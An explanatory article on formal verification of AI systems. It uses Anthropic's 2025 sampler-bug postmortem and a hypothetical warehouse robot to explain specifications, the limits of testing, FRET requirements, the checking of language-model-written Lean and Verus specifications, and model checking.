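# Formal verification of AI systems: checking that an implementation matches its design

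## What it means for an AI system to match its design

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system does what a precise description requires for every input the description covers, not just the inputs somebody tried. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to find bugs and security holes in ordinary software. For an AI system, the narrow question is whether what runs matches what people designed. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a component must do. The *implementation* is what engineers built: the source code, the trained weights, the compiled program and the machine that runs it.

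In August and September 2025, Claude, a family of language models from the AI company Anthropic, gave some users worse answers than usual for several weeks because its implementation did not match its design. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three separate errors in the software and servers around the trained networks, not to the networks themselves. One of the errors was in the code that picks the next word.

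A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate code called the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. To keep out nonsense, Anthropic's sampler considers only the most probable tokens, taking enough to reach a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. Finding these tokens requires sorting, which is slow because the networks are spread over tens of chips. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of them. Anthropic deliberately accepted this inaccuracy because a wrong entry at the bottom of the list hardly affects the text.

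The operation did not match its design when it ran. For certain configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together), it returned completely wrong results, sometimes leaving out the most probable token. Anthropic attributes this to a latent bug in XLA, the compiler that translates the code into TPU instructions. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company's engineers had seen a symptom in December 2024, when the top token occasionally vanished at a setting that should always choose it, and they had added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed a mismatch in numerical precision that they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper bug.

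Anthropic's usual checks did not show the damage. The company runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. But Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a lost token did not necessarily lower a benchmark score, and the scores were noisy. Whether the bug appeared also depended on things that should not matter, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Two other faults were producing different symptoms at the same time, and privacy controls kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed. Engineers never reproduced the bug on the Sonnet 4 model, and rolled the change back there as a precaution.

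InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an outside programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", meaning small tests of a single function. Hearn has a point, because "the list must contain the most probable token" is an exact requirement for one function, while a benchmark measures that function only through the behaviour of the whole system. Still, a unit test would have had to run on the right chip, at one of the bad batch sizes, and perhaps with the right neighbouring operations, and it would have passed on an ordinary processor.

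### From requirement to running machine

An AI system takes several forms before it runs, and each step from one form to the next can introduce an error. The example used throughout is a hypothetical warehouse robot. Its decision program reads messages about obstacles, and a small trained network sets its speed.

| Form | In the robot | How an error gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The robot must not run into people. | Its owners overlook a danger. |
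| Design | The decision program orders a stop when a message reports an obstacle within 1 metre. The network orders at most 0.5 metres per second when the nearest obstacle is within 3 metres. | The chosen distances do not keep people safe. |
| Source code | The decision program, and the code that trains and runs the network | A programmer lets a new message overwrite one that the program has not yet read. |
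| Trained weights | The numbers inside the speed network | The training code averages the gradients (the corrections it works out from examples) wrongly, or the examples leave a situation out. |
| Compiled program | Instructions for the robot's processor | The compiler changes a result while making the code faster. |
| Running machine | Processor, sensors, brakes, settings | A message arrives late, or a technician loads the wrong settings. |

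Anthropic's top-k bug belongs in the fifth row and the other two faults belong mostly in the sixth. Even a flawless proof about the sampler's source code would not have caught any of the three. In the second fault, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August and rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine load-balancing change. The third fault, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, so a user who asked something in English might see Thai script in the answer.

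Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, accept that proofs can link each stage of development to the next, from formal specification to final implementation. But they caution that a proof always concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, never the product itself in the world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical example of this gap in a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and checked them both by proof and by monitoring the arm as it ran. Some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation ran up against the limits of the physical hardware.

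The first step in the table differs in kind from the others because there is no precise statement above it to compare it with. Engineers describe this difference as one between *verification*, which checks whether a product meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA phrases the pair as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" GlobalSpec's textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits a similar pair, building the product right and building the right product, to the software engineer Barry Boehm in 1984.

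Suppose the robot needs two metres to brake from full speed, and someone steps out from behind a shelf a metre and a half ahead. The obstacle message arrives on time, the network orders 0.5 metres per second, and the decision program orders a stop at one metre. The robot still hits the person, even though every component met its specification. No proof against that specification could have revealed the mistake, which is the unstated assumption that obstacles come into view from far away. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer object to it, which is about as much as formal verification can do to help with validation.

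### What there is to prove

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe verification as deciding whether a formal model S of the system, operating in a formal model E of its environment, satisfies a property Φ. (A *formal model* is a mathematical description used for analysis, not a trained network, which engineers also call a model.) The proof depends on E, which is easy to forget. For example, a proof that the robot always stops in time may assume that a new obstacle message arrives every 50 milliseconds. If the sensor stops sending them, the proof is still valid, but it no longer shows that the robot will stop in time. Many specifications therefore state both the assumptions and what the component guarantees when they hold, which Farrell and colleagues call the assumption/guarantee style.

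The simplest thing to prove is a single property. If f is the function that the speed network computes, and d(x) is the distance to the nearest obstacle in input x, the limit in the design becomes

for all x with d(x) < 3: f(x) ≤ 0.5.

A network can satisfy this and still be useless. One that always orders a speed of zero does.

*Equivalence* is far more demanding. It holds between a reference version f and another version g, say a slow, plain program and a fast one, when both give the same output for every input:

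for all x: g(x) = f(x).

If g is equivalent to f, anything proved about f's outputs also holds for g's. For example, if f is proved never to command a speed above 0.5 metres per second near an obstacle, engineers don't need a separate proof for g. But exact equality is often stricter than engineers want. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digits, so engineers frequently require only that the outputs be equal to within a stated tolerance.

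*Refinement* handles specifications that leave some freedom. An implementation refines its specification when the specification allows every behaviour the implementation can show. For example, if a specification requires a stop order within 100 milliseconds, a program that always takes 40 milliseconds refines it. Refinement was the right relation for approximate top-k because Anthropic needed only a list whose errors stayed near the bottom, not the output of an exact sort. Refinement failed because the implementation could return a list without the top token, which the design did not allow. Anthropic also writes of "strict equivalence standards" for running Claude on three makes of chip, but the stated aim is that users get responses of the same quality on each. That requirement is looser than equality of outputs, but much harder to check without a definition of quality.

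When any of these relations fails, there is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that violates the specification. For the robot, it might be a run in which one message reports a person at 0.9 metres, a second message about a distant shelf overwrites the first before the program reads it, and the robot drives on. A counterexample may still exist however many runs succeed. Finding one proves that the relation fails, and an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong.

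A checking method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if it can prove every true property in its scope. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a program that always answers "not proved" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. For methods that check neural networks, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines completeness as always finding a violation if one exists "and resources permit", so a complete method can still run out of time or memory. Seshia and colleagues note that some verification questions about systems that mix software with physical motion are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. Engineers must then restrict the class of systems or give up soundness or completeness. When they keep soundness and give up completeness, the usual result is *false alarms*, which are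 warnings about errors that cannot occur.

### Why testing cannot cover every case

A small enough function can be checked by testing every possible input. A function of one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a computer that runs a billion tests a second can test them all in under five seconds. If somebody knows the right answer for each input, the result is as good as a proof, and better in one respect, because the test runs the compiled program on the real processor. With two such numbers there are 2^64 possible inputs, and the same computer needs about 585 years. If the robot's speed network takes five such numbers (the distance, bearing and approach speed of the nearest obstacle, the robot's own speed, and the weight of its load), there are 2^160 possible inputs, roughly 1.5 × 10^48, and testing them all would take more than 10^31 years.

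No distance sensor delivers 32 meaningful bits, but even at 12 bits a reading, five readings have 2^60 possible combinations, which would take 36 years to test. That estimate is for a function without memory, but the decision program's response depends on the messages it has already received, so each test case is a whole sequence of messages. If each message could take only a hundred values, there would be 10^20 possible sequences of ten messages.

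Testers check a sample of inputs and hope that the inputs in between behave similarly. This is sensible for a bridge, because one that holds ten tonnes and twenty will also hold fifteen. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity and fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A top-k operation that goes wrong only at certain batch sizes is an example of this.

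Testing a sample can still put an upper limit on how often failures occur. Suppose the chance of a failure is p in every hour of operation. The chance of n hours without failure is then (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). When pn = 3, this is about 5%. A tester who has observed n hours without failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n.

For critical systems in airliners, a common target is fewer than 10^-9 failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a one in ten chance of a single such failure over 30 years. Supporting the target by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a slightly different target, a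 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. They calculate that the expected wait for the first failure in testing is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini also use a Bayesian calculation to show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure can conclude only that the system has an even chance of running another t hours without failure.

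Engineers have looked for ways around this problem. One is to test faster than real time, which helps if the system seldom receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, could meet the target in 1.32 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which reads ten or more inputs a second. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, apparently because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases.

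By these numbers, testing is impractical only for extreme targets. A warehouse owner who can tolerate one failure in 10,000 hours needs 30,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred robots can log in under two weeks. But the test runs must resemble real use, and the software must not change, because any fix may introduce a new fault and the count then restarts from zero. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledge that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

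### Reasoning about all inputs at once

Formal methods avoid checking inputs one by one by reasoning about whole classes of inputs together, just as we can prove that the square of a real number is never negative without squaring every number. Most of the work discussed below uses three families of these methods.

*Model checking* examines every state that a formal model of a system can reach. The model usually consists of the system's possible states and the steps between them. The method is largely automatic, and when a property fails, it returns a step-by-step run that violates it, so it suits the robot's decision logic. However, the number of states can exceed any computer's memory. Because the result applies to the formal model, someone must also show that the code agrees with the model, which is called *conformance*.

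*Static analysis* examines source code without running it. Many tools only flag suspicious patterns. A sound analyser accounts for every possible run of the program by overestimating what can happen, which can cause false alarms. For example, it may treat a variable as ranging from 0 to 100 when the program only ever gives it even numbers.

*Theorem proving* requires the most human effort. An engineer states the property as a theorem and builds a proof, and a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks each step. The proof can cover any number of inputs and runs of any length, but someone has to understand why the code is correct in enough detail to write a proof that the program accepts. There is also always a *trusted base*, which is everything the proof doesn't check but that must be correct for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. If a proof covers only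 source code, the trusted base includes the compiler, as it would have included XLA.

### What learning changes

All of this assumes that someone can write the specification. The programmer who wrote the robot's decision program can, because each line has a reason that the programmer can usually state. A training procedure set the speed network's weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fitted a set of examples. No single weight has a purpose that an engineer could check it against, so the implementation is known exactly but the specification is missing.

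Seshia and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of writing a specification with the component of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. A formula over pixel values that picked out exactly the images of people would itself be a perfect recogniser, so anyone who could write it would not need to train a network. Farrell and colleagues report the same difficulty in specifying behaviour. Even "avoid collisions with pedestrians" is hard to define exactly, and being polite and letting people pass "when culturally appropriate" is harder still.

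Engineers can usually write a *partial* specification. For the speed network, it might require that the output always lie between zero and the robot's top speed, that it stay at or below 0.5 metres per second near an obstacle, and perhaps that a heavier load never raise it. These requirements are exact, and a proof can cover all 2^160 inputs. They don't define the best speed on a clear aisle, where the evidence is still a score on test examples. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. A requirement such as "the vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every object" does not mention the learned component and is far easier to state, but it is harder to prove because the proof must also cover sensors, brakes and the surroundings.

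A language model as a whole has no complete specification, because no formula defines a good answer to a user's question. But much of an AI system is not learned. The code that trains the model, the code that multiplies its matrices and the sampler that draws its next token are ordinary programs that can be specified in full. The bug that dropped Claude's most probable token was in this kind of code.

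## Choosing what to check and writing the specification

The warehouse robot's builders need at least one requirement that is exact enough to prove. Suppose they choose this one: whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres, the commanded speed is at most 0.5 metres per second. If D is the true distance to the nearest obstacle and v is the commanded speed, then at every moment of every run

if D < 2, then v ≤ 0.5.

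The design holds the speed network to a stricter limit, 0.5 metres per second within 3 metres, because the network receives d, the distance in the latest obstacle message, instead of D, and d may be inaccurate or out of date. The decision program either passes on the network's speed or orders a stop. The requirement therefore holds if d never exceeds D by more than 1 metre, because D < 2 then gives d < 3, and the network's limit gives v ≤ 0.5. A robot and a person approaching each other at a combined 4 metres per second use up this 1-metre margin in only a quarter of a second, the time in which five messages should arrive.

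### Matching methods to parts

Engineers can specify some parts of the robot completely, some partly and some hardly at all, and the most suitable method varies accordingly.

| Part | Specification | Method | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message handling and stop orders in the decision program | Full | Model checking | The faults depend on the order of events, and the tool tries every order. |
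| Source code of all the programs, for faults such as reading outside an array | Full | Static analysis | It works on the code itself, and nobody has to write a specification for such faults. |
| Code that multiplies matrices or averages gradients | Full, as a formula | Theorem proving | The result must hold for arrays of any size. |
| Speed network | Partial: limits on its output | Verifiers for neural networks | They work on the actual weights and cover every input. |
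| Recognising obstacles in sensor data | None that is exact | Testing, and monitoring in operation | There is no formula for "obstacle" to prove anything against. |

The decision program appears in two rows because a model checker explores every order of messages only in a formal model, which may not match the code.

In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell and colleagues describe how builders of real robots have divided the work in similar ways. Care-O-bot, a household robot at the University of Hertfordshire, chooses its actions by explicit rules, so researchers model-checked its decision-making. An underwater vehicle that follows pipes uses neural networks to interpret sonar, and its developers verified the networks as well as parts of the whole control loop. In a simulated warehouse, a team monitored the distance between a gantry robot and a human worker at runtime. For an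 inspection rover, researchers wrote down what each of four components assumes and guarantees, then verified each component with a method that suited it.

To make the choice more systematic, one group of contributors to the report rated each robot from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as how open its environment is and how quickly a human would have to take over. The group suggested rating the methods on the same scales to see which fit. It calls its ratings subjective and hasn't rated the methods, so for now the scheme mainly helps a team discuss the choice.

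The last row is the hardest. The robot's requirement avoids the difficulty by describing the whole system without mentioning any learned component, as Seshia and colleagues advise. They think an approximate specification is enough for testing the perception component itself, and a program can infer one from examples of the component's behaviour. The proof about the whole system then depends on assumptions about its surroundings, and Seshia and colleagues want designers to look for assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs.

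The robot can't monitor whether d exceeds D by more than a metre, because it has no second way of measuring D, but it can monitor the age of the latest message. If that age stays below 0.1 seconds and nothing approaches faster than 4 metres per second, delay accounts for at most 0.4 metres of the error, which leaves 0.6 metres for the sensor. Only tests can support the assumption that the sensor stays within that limit. If the sensor misses a person, d is the distance to something else and the error has no limit. Specifying the whole system turns the perception problem into an assumption, which is useful but doesn't solve it. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still list the specification of perception as an open need. They add that an error rate alone would not be enough, because mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

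### Forms of specification

A *temporal-logic property* describes whole runs of a system. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment", and X means "at the next moment". The robot's requirement becomes

G (D < 2 → v ≤ 0.5).

A *precondition and postcondition* describe one call of one function, and together they form its contract. The precondition is what the function may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition is what it must then guarantee about its output. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, mark them with the words "requires" and "ensures". For the function that returns the commanded speed, the same requirement reads

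requires 0 ≤ d ≤ D + 1
ensures D < 2 → 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.5.

D appears only in the contract, and the program never reads it. The contract makes the assumption about the messages explicit, but it covers only calls that take place. If the program's last order before freezing was full speed, the robot keeps driving at full speed towards the obstacle even though every completed call met its contract, so the temporal property is false for that run.

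A *reference implementation* is the slow, simple program that a faster version must match. It suits matrix multiplication, where the simple version is three nested loops. It defines the output for every input, but any bug in it becomes part of the specification.

A *lookup table* lists the right output for each range of inputs. Some designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems have used very large ones. The robot's table might give 0 metres per second below 1 metre, 0.5 from 1 to 3 metres, and 1.5 beyond that. Anyone can review this table row by row. But a table covering all five of the network's inputs, with 20 ranges for each, would have 3.2 million rows.

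### Turning English into logic

Few engineers write temporal logic comfortably, and *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) warns that those who try often make errors. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, lets them write in a restricted English called FRETISH and generates the formula. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, list its five fields: scope (the mode of operation), condition, component, timing and response. The robot's requirement needs no scope:

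Whenever obstacle_distance < 2 Robot shall immediately satisfy commanded_speed <= 0.5

This corresponds to the G formula above. Small changes of wording alter the meaning more than an English reader would expect. With "upon" in place of "whenever", FRET generates a formula of a different shape, which Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, show for a robot that helps people to dress. If c is the condition and r the response, it amounts to

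G ((¬c ∧ X c) → X r) ∧ (c → r).

With "upon", the response is required only when the condition *becomes* true, or at the start if the condition is already true then. Suppose the distance to an obstacle falls from 2.1 to 1.9 to 1.7 metres while the commanded speed goes from 1.5 to 0.5 and back to 1.5. That run satisfies the "upon" version and violates the "whenever" version. Leaving out the timing is just as risky, because FRET then uses "eventually", so a robot that rushes past somebody and slows down in the next aisle meets the requirement. Even "immediately" refers only to the same step in the formal description. As Chakraborty and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that the physical robot reacts without delay.

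*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) recommends FRET's simulator and its explanations in words and diagrams for clarifying such subtleties. An engineer can enter the run above and see which version it violates. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), on an aircraft-engine controller, notes that FRETISH has no way to write "for every" or "there exists". This is one reason to phrase the robot's rule in terms of the nearest obstacle. The industrial partner in the engine project found FRET useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement.

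That can involve a lot of thinking. For the dressing robot, Chakraborty and colleagues spent ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, turning 146 requirements in English into 117 distinct ones in FRETISH. Some requirements were duplicates, and others contained several obligations. Vague words had to be replaced with numbers. In one requirement "timely" became "within 30 seconds", and in another "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's laboratory experience, so they are decisions about the robot that nobody had made explicit before.

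The team then checked *realisability*, meaning whether any implementation could satisfy all the requirements together. One requirement was that the robot confirm an ambiguous or risky command at once, while two others were that it first use more than one mode of communication in certain situations. If such a command comes in one of those situations, no program can do both. In four of the six groups of requirements, the tool also found that the team had not fully specified the robot's starting state. Several checks ran out of time.

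### How a specification goes wrong

A specification is too weak if it allows behaviour the user doesn't intend, and too strong if it forbids behaviour the user does intend (*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, 2026). No program can fully check for these faults, because only the user knows what they intend.

The most extreme fault is a premise that can never hold. Suppose the robot's sensor reports distances in millimetres and can't measure less than 50. One engineer adds that lower bound to the rule for the network, while another writes the 2 and means metres:

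for all x with d(x) ≥ 50 and d(x) < 2: f(x) ≤ 0.5.

No number is at least 50 and also less than 2, so the rule applies to no input. Logicians call such a rule *vacuously* true, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true. A verifier will prove this rule for any network, including one that always outputs a full-speed command.

A weak postcondition is harder to notice than one that rules nothing out, because it does reject some results. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a shortest list from a collection of lists. A language model wrote a contract that fixed the length of the result but didn't require the result to come from the collection. For a collection holding [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows the answer [9]. A contract for Anthropic's top-k operation that only required the returned list to contain k tokens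 would have accepted a list without the most probable token.

A missing assumption usually makes a statement false, and the failed proof exposes the omission. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook statement that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes the matrices are invertible, but the formal version omits this, and Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix is then a counterexample. If the robot's contract omitted d ≤ D + 1, a counterexample would be a person at 1.5 metres, an old message giving the distance as 4 metres, and a commanded speed of 1.5. But if an engineer writes d throughout, as if it were the true distance, the proof will succeed without exposing the problem.

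In Verus, programmers can also hide a gap inside the proof with an "assume" statement, which makes Verus accept a claim without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that such statements masked weakened specifications in code that Verus still marked as verified.

### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write specifications as well as proofs. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof, but it accepts a specification that is well formed and has the wrong meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an agent built on GPT-5.2, which translated 400 graduate-level mathematical statements from textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed. Two language models then scored each accepted translation for faithfulness from 0 to 10, and only 60.5% of the 400 received at least 9 from both. In a revised version of the study, with 227 statements,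 the figures were 87.2% and 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of the 67 translations that Lean accepted but the scoring models rejected, so nearly a quarter of the 227 statements had translations that were well formed but wrong.

When the agent could see Lean's error messages and try again, the share of well-formed statements rose by 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted as faithful rose by only 27.

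Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced in a single attempt without tools, compared with 20.7% of its own single attempts. Two language models reviewed the 54 well-formed translations that the judge rejected. They classed only 4 as translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. The true error rate is uncertain, because one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the textbooks may have been in the models' training data.

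The judge's poor record on the newer models has a simple explanation. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10%, the share of the judge's rejections that are real errors falls from 79% when 30% of the translations are wrong to 8% when 1% are wrong. So as the writer makes fewer errors, a larger share of the judge's rejections are false alarms.

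Wang and colleagues ran four workflows and five language models on 762 Rust programming tasks, which produced 13,716 files, each meant to contain a program, a contract and a proof. Verus accepted about half. They then checked whether each accepted file's contract was vacuous, whether it gave the right verdict on known inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. Many of the rest failed only the equivalence proof and may still be correct, because a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference. Roughly a quarter of the accepted files had contracts shown to be faulty by a counterexample or a proof of vacuity.

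A higher acceptance rate also did not reliably mean better contracts. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow got 77.0% of tasks past the verifier, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that every possible output satisfies, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. The models in this study are well behind current ones, so these rates probably overstate how often a model writes a bad contract today, though a bad contract can still pass in the same ways.

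A translator can also do harm by silently correcting a mistake in a requirement. A faithful translation keeps the mistake, and the failed proof then reveals it. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes survive translation. They had a language model alter each of 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make it invalid. Eight translation systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover proved an altered step, the translator had probably corrected the mistake.

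All four systems trained for translation did this often. Goedel was the best of them on correct steps, but also the most likely to repair wrong ones in the three hardest of the four problem sets. When one altered step involved the equation 3^x = 5, Kimina declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the false step became vacuously true, like the robot's rule with the mixed units. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made silent repairs much less often. The test covers mathematics, not software requirements, and it gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translations because it can't detect one that changes what a step is about but keeps the right truth value.

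### Checking the specification itself

The easiest check is whether the premises can all be true together. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers and data structures can be satisfied, will immediately find that no d is both at least 50 and less than 2.

Testing a specification against known cases catches more errors. The robot's rule should allow a speed of 0.5 with an obstacle at 1.5 metres and forbid a speed of 1.0 there. The rule with the mixed units allows both, so the forbidden case exposes the error. Allowed cases alone would not, because a specification that is too weak accepts them all. In the study by Wang and colleagues, known cases showed that 23.6% of the contracts Verus had accepted were wrong. But of the contracts that passed every available case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

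Engineers can find out what a set of cases misses by planting errors in the contract. Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to contracts they had already proved equivalent to the reference, such as deleting a clause or turning "greater than" into "at least". The cases exposed 81.8% of the changes, including 334 of 415 weakened postconditions but none of the 72 strengthened ones. The existing program already met the stricter postconditions, so its correct outputs still passed. Such a contract causes harm only when somebody writes a different, equally correct program and the verifier rejects it. Engineers can also test the contract by planting errors in the program. If an engineer changes the robot's limit from 0.5 to 5 and the proof still succeeds, the contract doesn't constrain that number.

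Repeated failure to prove a property can also indicate an error in the specification. *KVerus* (2026) describes a proof-writing tool that kept failing on one step of an operating system's locking protocol because its specification was wrong. Human experts still had to decide how to fix the specification.

Somebody also has to compare the formal text with what people want, and a language model is only a moderately good substitute for a human reviewer. *claimcheck* (2026) gave models 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. A third of the pairs had been reworded without changing their meaning, so that spotting an edit was not enough. When asked directly whether a pair matched, the models disputed 20% of the Dafny contracts that did match their requirements, and missed a quarter of the cases where the requirement was at fault. They did better when another model first translated the formal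 text back into English without seeing the requirement.

Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Wang and colleagues examined 61 suspicious reference contracts from the published tasks and judged 36 probably defective. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of their expert reviewers agreed only 70 to 75% of the time on the Lean translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Chakraborty and colleagues had two experts check every formal requirement for the dressing robot. One checked whether it described what the robot should do, and the other checked whether the FRETISH meant what its writer thought it meant.

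## Model checking the decision logic

To model-check the robot's decision program, an engineer describes it as a set of *states* (snapshots of the system) and *transitions* (single steps from one state to the next).

A small formal model of the robot records three things. The mode is Drive, Slow or Stop, where Slow stands for the network's limit of 0.5 metres per second. An obstacle is either present (within 3 metres) or not. The message queue has a single slot, which is empty or holds the message "clear" or "obstacle". This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states. Each step lasts 50 milliseconds, and four things happen in it:

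1. If the slot holds a message, the program reads it and sets the mode. "Clear" leads to Drive, and "obstacle" leads to Slow or Stop.
2. The sensor sends a message about what it sees now. If the slot is full, the queue drops the new message.
3. The program removes the message it has read from the slot.
4. An obstacle may appear or go away.

The first and last of these allow more than one outcome, because the model omits the exact distance that determines whether the robot slows or stops, and because the robot does not control obstacles. The checker explores every possible outcome.

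### Searching every state

The search begins at the initial state, which for the robot is Drive with no obstacle and an empty slot. The checker works out every state one step away. There are two, because the sensor has sent "clear" and an obstacle either has or hasn't appeared. The checker then works out the successors of those two, and so on. It keeps a list of the states it has visited so that it explores each only once. After five steps it has visited all 18 states. The sixth step produces nothing new, so the search ends. However long the robot runs, it can never be in a state outside this list.

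If the property concerns single states, the checker only has to test it in each state it visits. Engineers call such a property an *invariant*. In *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (2026), Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues give the example of three computers that elect a leader, with the invariant that there are never two leaders. They wrote the model in TLA+, a widely used language for such models. TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, found that the invariant holds in all 38 reachable states. When they changed one rule so that a computer could vote twice, TLC returned a six-step run that ends with two leaders.

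The robot's property covers several moments: if an obstacle appears and stays, the robot must be in Slow or Stop within two steps. Let b mean "an obstacle is present and the mode is Drive". The property is then that b never holds at three successive moments:

G ¬(b ∧ X b ∧ X X b).

To find a run that violates this property, the checker adds a counter that goes up by one at each moment when b holds and resets to zero when b doesn't. It then searches as before, but over pairs of a state and a count. Reaching a count of 3 is a violation, and if the search ends without reaching one, no run violates the property. For other temporal properties, a checker can build a similar monitor automatically from the formula.

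For the robot, the checker finds a violation after three steps:

| Moment | Mode | Obstacle | Slot | Count | What has just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive | no | empty | 0 | The robot starts. |
| 1 | Drive | yes | "clear" | 1 | The sensor sends "clear", and then an obstacle appears. |
| 2 | Drive | yes | empty | 2 | The program reads "clear". The sensor sends "obstacle", but the slot is still full, so the queue drops the message. |
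| 3 | Drive | yes | "obstacle" | 3 | The program finds nothing to read. The sensor sends "obstacle" again, and the queue keeps it. |

The robot slows at moment 4, one step too late. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels an extra 7.5 centimetres. If the queue had ten slots and had filled with "clear" messages while the program was busy, the robot would slow about half a second late and travel about 75 centimetres too far. If the obstacle appears one step (50 milliseconds) later, when the slot is empty, the robot slows in time, so a test with that timing would miss the fault.

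Swapping the second and third events repairs the model, because the program then empties the slot before the sensor sends. The checker now finds 13 reachable states, and the count is at most 2 in all of them, which proves the property for the repaired model.

A design that lets each new message overwrite the old one would also pass this check. But overwriting was the fault in the earlier example, where a message about a distant shelf replaced one about a person at 0.9 metres. Checking this model can't expose that fault because each message in it describes the whole scene. If the real sensor sends a separate message for each object, the engineer needs a different model.

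The two properties above are *safety* properties, which limit what may happen. In one version of the election that Mészáros and colleagues describe, a typing error prevents every action and the safety check still passes. Engineers therefore add *liveness* properties, which require that something eventually happens. No finite run can violate a liveness property, because the event might still happen later. But a system with finitely many states can run forever only by revisiting a state, so the checker looks for a loop in which the required event never happens.

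If the model allowed the program to skip a reading when it was busy, the checker would find a loop in which an obstacle is present, the slot holds "clear" and the program skips every turn. An engineer could exclude that loop with a *fairness* assumption, which requires that an action that stays possible eventually happens. But fairness sets no deadline, so the two-step property would still fail.

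### When there are too many states

Adding components or detail to a model can greatly increase its number of states, a problem called the *state explosion*. The election that Mészáros and colleagues describe has 38 states with three computers and more than a million with nine. Ten independent copies of the robot would have 18^10 states, about 3.6 trillion, and at ten bytes each the list of visited states would fill 36 terabytes. If the model held the obstacle's distance as a 12-bit number, both in the world and in the message, a single robot would have about 50 million states. Engineers have three main remedies for this growth.

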